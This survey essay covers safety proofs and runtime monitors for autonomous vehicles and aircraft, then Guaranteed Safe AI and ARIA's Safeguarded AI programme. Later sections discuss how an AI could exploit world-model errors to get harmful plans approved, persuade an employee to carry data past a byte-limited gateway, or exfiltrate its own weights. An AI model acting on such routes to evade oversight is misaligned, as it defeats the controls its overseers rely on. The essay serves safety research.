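If any of these happens, the car alerts its driver at least one step before it could lose sight of B. A driver who needs 5 seconds to respond can rely on this alert only if a step lasts at least 5 seconds. The engineer cannot require more steps of warning, because C can force the failure within two steps of the starting position, so even a two-step warning would have to come before any car moved.

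Seshia acknowledges that the method does not scale well to large problems, depends on dividing the road into squares in a meaningful way, and uses a highly simplified sensor model.

### Treating the network's estimates as the interface

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed a camera-based system without modelling the scene the camera sees. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Its neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller steers accordingly. They let these estimates be arbitrarily wrong and calculated the weakest condition the estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay on the taxiway and within 35 degrees of the right heading.

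Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly estimates that it is too far left. The controller turns right, which in the model takes the aircraft to the right side of the taxiway, pointing right. Only a left turn is now safe, so the monitor halts the system if the next estimate would make the controller do anything else. The monitor can deduce the aircraft's position from the starting point and the commands, but only because the modelled aircraft always responds to a command in the same way. A gust of wind, which is not in the model, could make the deduction wrong.

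The monitors were small enough to run easily. The simplest had 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. When the researchers divided the taxiway more finely, the monitor had 301 states and the system 92,709, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

A monitor that can observe fewer variables has to be stricter, because it must reject any situation it cannot distinguish from a dangerous one. In some systems, no condition on the observable variables can guarantee safety.

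Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would intervene. The probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run got longer, but it rose more slowly for a more accurate network. This happens whenever the risk per step does not fall. With a 1% chance of an alarm at each step, for example, the chance of at least one is 63% after 100 steps and 99.3% after 500.

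### Learning assumptions from failed tests

Assumption mining infers a condition from examples. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes EPIcuRus, a tool that runs many tests on a component and records which inputs lead to failures. It then evolves formulas that separate the passing inputs from the failing ones, and a model checker tries to prove that the component meets its requirement whenever the formula holds.

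One test case was the software that controls a satellite's orientation. When the satellite already points the right way, the software should command almost no turning force. The software failed this requirement when its inputs were unrestricted, although its algorithm had no fault. To exclude the irrelevant inputs, the engineers wrote their own assumption, a ten-term formula that combines the satellite's rotation speeds with the momentum of its reaction wheels.

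EPIcuRus found a provably sufficient assumption in 31 of 32 cases drawn from this satellite and a set of Lockheed Martin benchmarks. For the satellite, however, the engineers had to choose between a learned formula close to their own, which the model checker could not prove sufficient, and a simpler formula that was proven sufficient but stricter than necessary. The tool took about six hours to find the simpler formula with its proof.

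The tool searches for conditions on a component's existing inputs. This suits a satellite component whose inputs engineers can list, but the search will not reveal that an input is missing.

### Which assumptions researchers state

A monitor can check only the assumptions that somebody has identified. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 topics, for a total of 637 labels:

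| Group of topics | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as how a model simplifies the system | 53.8% |
| External constraints, including other agents and human behaviour | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as starting states and limits on actuators | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Human behaviour on its own accounted for less than 6% of the labels. Safety guarantees came with perception assumptions less often than feasibility or performance guarantees did, even though a missed obstacle clearly threatens safety.

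The survey excluded research on human-machine interaction, which partly explains the low figure for human behaviour. Some papers may also include assumptions about perception within more general assumptions about the model. But if a proof depends on detecting every pedestrian within 50 m and the paper never states this, nobody will build a monitor for that condition.

### Monitoring Autoware's controller

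*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the combination of proof and monitor to Autoware, a full driving program. Autoware's controller receives a planned path as a series of target points and calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. Its code was too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify a simpler model, in which the controller may choose any curve and acceleration that meet certain constraints. A separate program then checked whether the real controller kept to those constraints.

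Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators, and cut the recordings into overlapping stretches. In this table, a car reaches its target if it passes within 0.2 m of the point, at a speed within 0.8 m/s of the planned one:

| Result | Simple simulator | Physics-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| No violation, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
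| No violation, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Violation, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Violation, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The monitor never approved a stretch that met the starting conditions but missed its target. About 16% of its alarms were unnecessary in the simple simulator, and about 10% in the other. Tightening the position requirement to 0.05 m raised the simple simulator's share to about 25%.

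The zeros are experimental results, because Ishii proved that some sequence of commands reaches the target but not that Autoware will choose one. The monitor checked recordings after each drive, although Ishii considers it fast enough to run in a moving car. Its constraints concern how well the car follows its planned path, so a car could satisfy all of them while following a path through a pedestrian it had not detected.

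### Learned monitors

When a system's state is hidden, a monitor can only estimate the risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The monitor receives noisy camera readings of the vehicles' positions and must decide whether the aircraft should abort the landing.

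Skurka and colleagues learn an interval hidden Markov model from simulated runs. The model gives a range for the probability of each move, as an interval MDP does, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor calculates the highest risk consistent with these ranges and the readings so far, and raises an alarm if that risk exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

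Even a monitor that knows all the true probabilities makes mistakes. Suppose the same readings occur in ten situations, two of which end in a collision. Sounding an alarm every time would produce eight false alarms, while never sounding one would miss both collisions. More training data will not help the monitor tell these situations apart, though a better sensor might.

In one version of the runway example, the learned monitor came close to the ideal one. Averaged over all thresholds, the ideal monitor missed 72.5% of dangerous runs and raised false alarms in 16.4% of safe ones. The learned monitor missed 71.3% and raised false alarms in 17.4%. The miss rates are high because the average includes thresholds at which the monitors rarely sound an alarm.

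The method learns probabilities, but engineers must supply the states and possible moves. When Skurka and colleagues deliberately withheld some variables, the learned monitor was no longer guaranteed to approach the ideal one. In a test based on the board game snakes and ladders, the monitor then underestimated the risk for some runs. Size also caused problems on the two largest runway models, where one monitor's estimates were far from the ideal values and the other calculation did not finish within 12 hours.

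### What happens after the alarm

An alarm protects people only if the system has something safe to do next. Seshia suggests switching to a degraded mode that guarantees a weaker property Φ′, such as avoiding collisions without making progress. Let F be the system in that mode. The engineer then has another claim to prove:

F ∥ E ⊨ (Ψ′ ⟹ Φ′), starting from every state in which the alarm can sound

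The fallback's assumption Ψ′ has to hold in the situations where Ψ has just failed. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe manoeuvres partly meet this requirement, because the verifier approves each one before the car might need it. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the matter open, as their model ends when the monitor halts the system. Stopping may be acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, but an aircraft about to land needs a proven way to climb again. Engineers could also monitor Ψ′ and add another fallback, but there would still be no fallback if the last one's assumption failed.

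A single cause can also make both the normal mode and the fallback fail. Suppose the car in Seshia's lane-change example meets ice that reduces its braking from 5 to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, its stopping distance grows from 40 m to 100 m. If the car measures grip only by braking, the monitor detects the ice only after the car has begun an emergency stop that needs the missing grip. Slowing down whenever the temperature is near freezing would help, but only engineers who had already listed ice as a variable would add that rule.

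## Proofs about general AI systems acting in the world

An automated car affects people mostly through where it drives, but a general-purpose AI system can affect them through the advice it gives, the software it writes and the machines it controls. A proof that such a system is safe needs an environment model that covers all of these effects, including what people do in response.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building proofs about general AI systems that act in the world. It argues that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. For example, OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

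### World model, specification and verifier

The proposed design has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation. These correspond to the inputs and output of any other verification problem:

| | Device driver | Emergency braking | General AI system |
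|---|---|---|---|
| System S | The driver's code | Camera, neural network, controller and car | The AI and the software around it |
| Environment E | A model of Windows | Traffic, pedestrians and the driver | The world model, including users and society |
| Property Φ | Rules for calling the kernel | Keep at least 5 m away | A limit on harm |

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a simulator that engineers have trained on data and cannot inspect. At level 3, experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, somebody has proved that it over-approximates the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model, because the proof holds in every possible world. Dalrymple and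 colleagues suggest level 5 for sensors but accept that nobody can model social phenomena so rigorously.

They also doubt that anyone can write an understandable and highly accurate model of human behaviour. They suggest modelling each person nondeterministically instead, the approach that limited the car to walking pace in the kerb example. The pedestrian in that example had a top speed, but there is no comparable limit on what someone might do after reading a chatbot's advice.

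The specification is also harder to write. The braking example needed only a distance, but whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people also disagree about what counts as harm, and that a rule against lying has similar problems.

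### What critics doubt

Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann considered the most substantive critiques to be an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Critics mainly object that a proof applies to symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of a body, a mind or a society. Synthetic DNA is a common example, because proving that a new sequence cannot hurt anyone seems to require predicting how a new virus would behave in the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compared the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

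AI may greatly speed up that progress, but a perfect theory would still need data about particular bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing out that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is poisonous.

A safety proof does not always need a full simulation, however. A DNA synthesiser that refused every sequence it could not prove harmless would be safe even with a crude model of biology, but it would also refuse most useful work. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be "non-vacuous", meaning precise enough to approve a useful system.

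### The proponents' replies

Some critics understood the proposal as promising that nothing will ever go wrong. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. The world model can also include doubts about its own accuracy. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, whatever happened earlier. If the AI provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it will do so in reality with a probability of at least

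(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If the probability of failure at each step, ε, is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the probability of no failure is 99.6% after an hour, 92% after a day and 7.5% after 30 days. This supports the suggestion to approve a system for a limited period and then verify it again. But ε is hard to estimate for situations that have never occurred.

The AI's choices can also make ε too low. Suppose an AI considers a million plans, and errors in the world model cause the verifier to approve 100 harmful ones. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being among them. But if the same errors make those plans look more effective than the rest, an AI that picks the most promising plan will choose one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications can fail in a similar way, because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may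 stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

Another reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a verifier needs a model that covers every employee and every plan, while an AI trying to deceive one employee only needs to predict that employee well enough for one plan to work, and can try again if it fails. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across a neural network in a form that no verifier can use.

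Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and the public can then challenge them. This is a good reason to write such models, but the assumptions may still be false.

They also recommend monitoring the AI for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. The commenter who doubted over-approximations thought monitoring was an excellent idea but asked why anyone with a guarantee would need it. Monitoring is needed because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. It helps more with some harms than others, since a backup controller can stop a car but can't make someone forget a false claim.

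### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test covered here of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) said the programme aimed to combine scientific world models with proofs to build "gatekeeper" AI, which would identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

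The programme has since changed course. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that the programme had cancelled a plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof instead.

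ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has taken over as director and Dalrymple has become technical adviser. In a funding call open until 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

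ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA does not say that world models had failed. The existing cyber-physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will finish as planned, and ARIA still hopes to model power grids and clinical trials before the programme ends in late 2027. But the first demonstrations will be in software, where the environment is easiest to describe.

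### Cheaper proofs and the accuracy of the model

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still listed the labour of writing proofs as a serious obstacle, even for fairly simple software. That obstacle is shrinking quickly, because AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems. People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

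A theorem in pure mathematics has no environment, so it doesn't need to be compared with the world once the checker accepts the proof. A safety guarantee for an AI system also depends on whether the world model allows everything that can really happen, and better provers don't reduce that uncertainty. Ammann expects that, as proving scales up, trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?").

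Proofs that are easy to produce help indirectly. An engineer who is unsure how people will behave can check the system against a thousand different models of their behavior instead of one, and find out which assumptions the result depends on, though all thousand may still leave out the same thing.

### World models written by language models

If AI can write the proofs, it might also write the world models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal models that list the participants, their possible actions and their consequences, and what each participant can observe.

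The researchers had written their own reference models for nine simple games. Of 135 generated models, 134 passed a strict check for whether the model ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average agreement was 0.366 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the instructions had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states.

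The language models mostly added things to the games. In open-ended situations, such as sharing scarce resources, four of the five mostly left things out, and included on average only 21–38% of the features the researchers expected. For a safety proof, leaving things out is more dangerous than adding them.

Small changes in wording also mattered. In one scene, a robot was arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh, where the host wanted mixed seating and the venue preferred to separate men and women. When the description named Saudi Arabia, one language model produced five possible endings and another produced two.

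Low agreement does not prove that a model is wrong, since two good models can describe the same game at different levels of detail. Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether the differences would change a safety verdict. A stronger language model might match the references more often, but an open-ended situation has no single correct model to compare with.

Automatic repair works better when a person can state what the formal model should do. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses one language model to plan a formal model from a written description and another to write it. A model checker tests the formal model against properties the user has supplied, each with its expected answer. If an answer differs, a language model uses the counterexample to revise the formal model, up to five times. The method had a high success rate on 40 systems.

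This suits a model of something the user is designing, because the user decides how it should behave. The same loop could hide a danger when the model describes an environment. Suppose a user models the pedestrian with three states, along with the controller that brakes only at "lane", and expects the answer "safe". The model checker finds the run from kerb to lane. Deleting that step from the modelled pedestrian's behaviour would produce the expected answer, but real pedestrians would still step off the kerb.

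Checking a model against the world takes observations, which are hard to get and sometimes misleading. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots and other physical equipment. It concludes that writing the programs is becoming easy, but trustworthy evidence about them remains hard to get. In one benchmark it cites, the best of 13 AI judges scored 0.77 at telling whether a robot had succeeded, where guessing would score 0.5.

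In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that an agent should keep measuring how far to trust each part of its world model. For example, a delivery robot in a warehouse might find a shortcut that its model predicts is safe only because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified until the robot has more data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and does not test it.

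### Properties of a software interface

Some useful safety properties can be proved without a model of people. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends proving that an AI agent can reach only approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, and that no agent can send out more than a set amount of data.

Take the limit on data. All of the agent's messages pass through a small program, the gateway, which keeps a count c of the bytes sent so far that day. The limit is B. When the agent tries to send m bytes, the gateway follows one rule:

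- If c + m ≤ B, it sends the message and adds m to c.
- Otherwise, it refuses.

The count starts at zero and no step can take it above B, so the agent never exceeds the limit. If B is one gigabyte, an agent would need 1,000 days to send out a one-terabyte copy of its own neural network.

In this proof, the gateway is the system S and the AI is part of the environment E. The model of the AI can let it try to send any message at any time, because the gateway always has a safe response. The proof therefore holds however intelligent or hostile the AI is. Like a device driver, the gateway has a complete list of inputs, documented behaviour on the other side of the interface, and exact code to check.

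The proof still assumes that every message goes through the gateway and that the hardware works. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. An AI could also persuade an employee to carry the data out on a disk, in which case the data would leave without the gateway exceeding its limit.

### Effects on people

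A limit on bytes says nothing about what the bytes do to the person who reads them. The same gap separates other interface properties from the effects that people care about:

| Property of the interface | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| A DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a given list | Nothing it makes can cause disease |
| An AI agent cannot open medical records without permission | Its medical advice does not hurt patients |
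| A chatbot can send messages only to approved users | Its messages do not deceive them |

Deception depends on what the listener already believes. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a saver that a fund has grown by 8% a year for ten years. A saver who knows that the fund's manager has just left can weigh the figure sensibly, while one who doesn't know may be badly misled. The words are the same in both cases, so a verifier can't tell the cases apart from the text alone and needs a model of the listener.

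Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The obvious candidate lets a reader draw any conclusion from any sentence. Every sentence could then deceive somebody, so only a chatbot that says nothing would pass. If the model instead assumed a reasonable, attentive reader, a chatbot could pass while still answering users, but the proof would not cover people who are tired, trusting or new to the subject. Engineers could instead measure how often users are misled, but those measurements may become outdated as users get used to the chatbot and read its answers differently, or when a new version misleads them in new ways.

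Engineers can avoid some of these problems by limiting what an AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proven statements to a library. Such an AI would have little opportunity to manipulate anyone, but it also could not advise a patient, negotiate a contract or teach a child.
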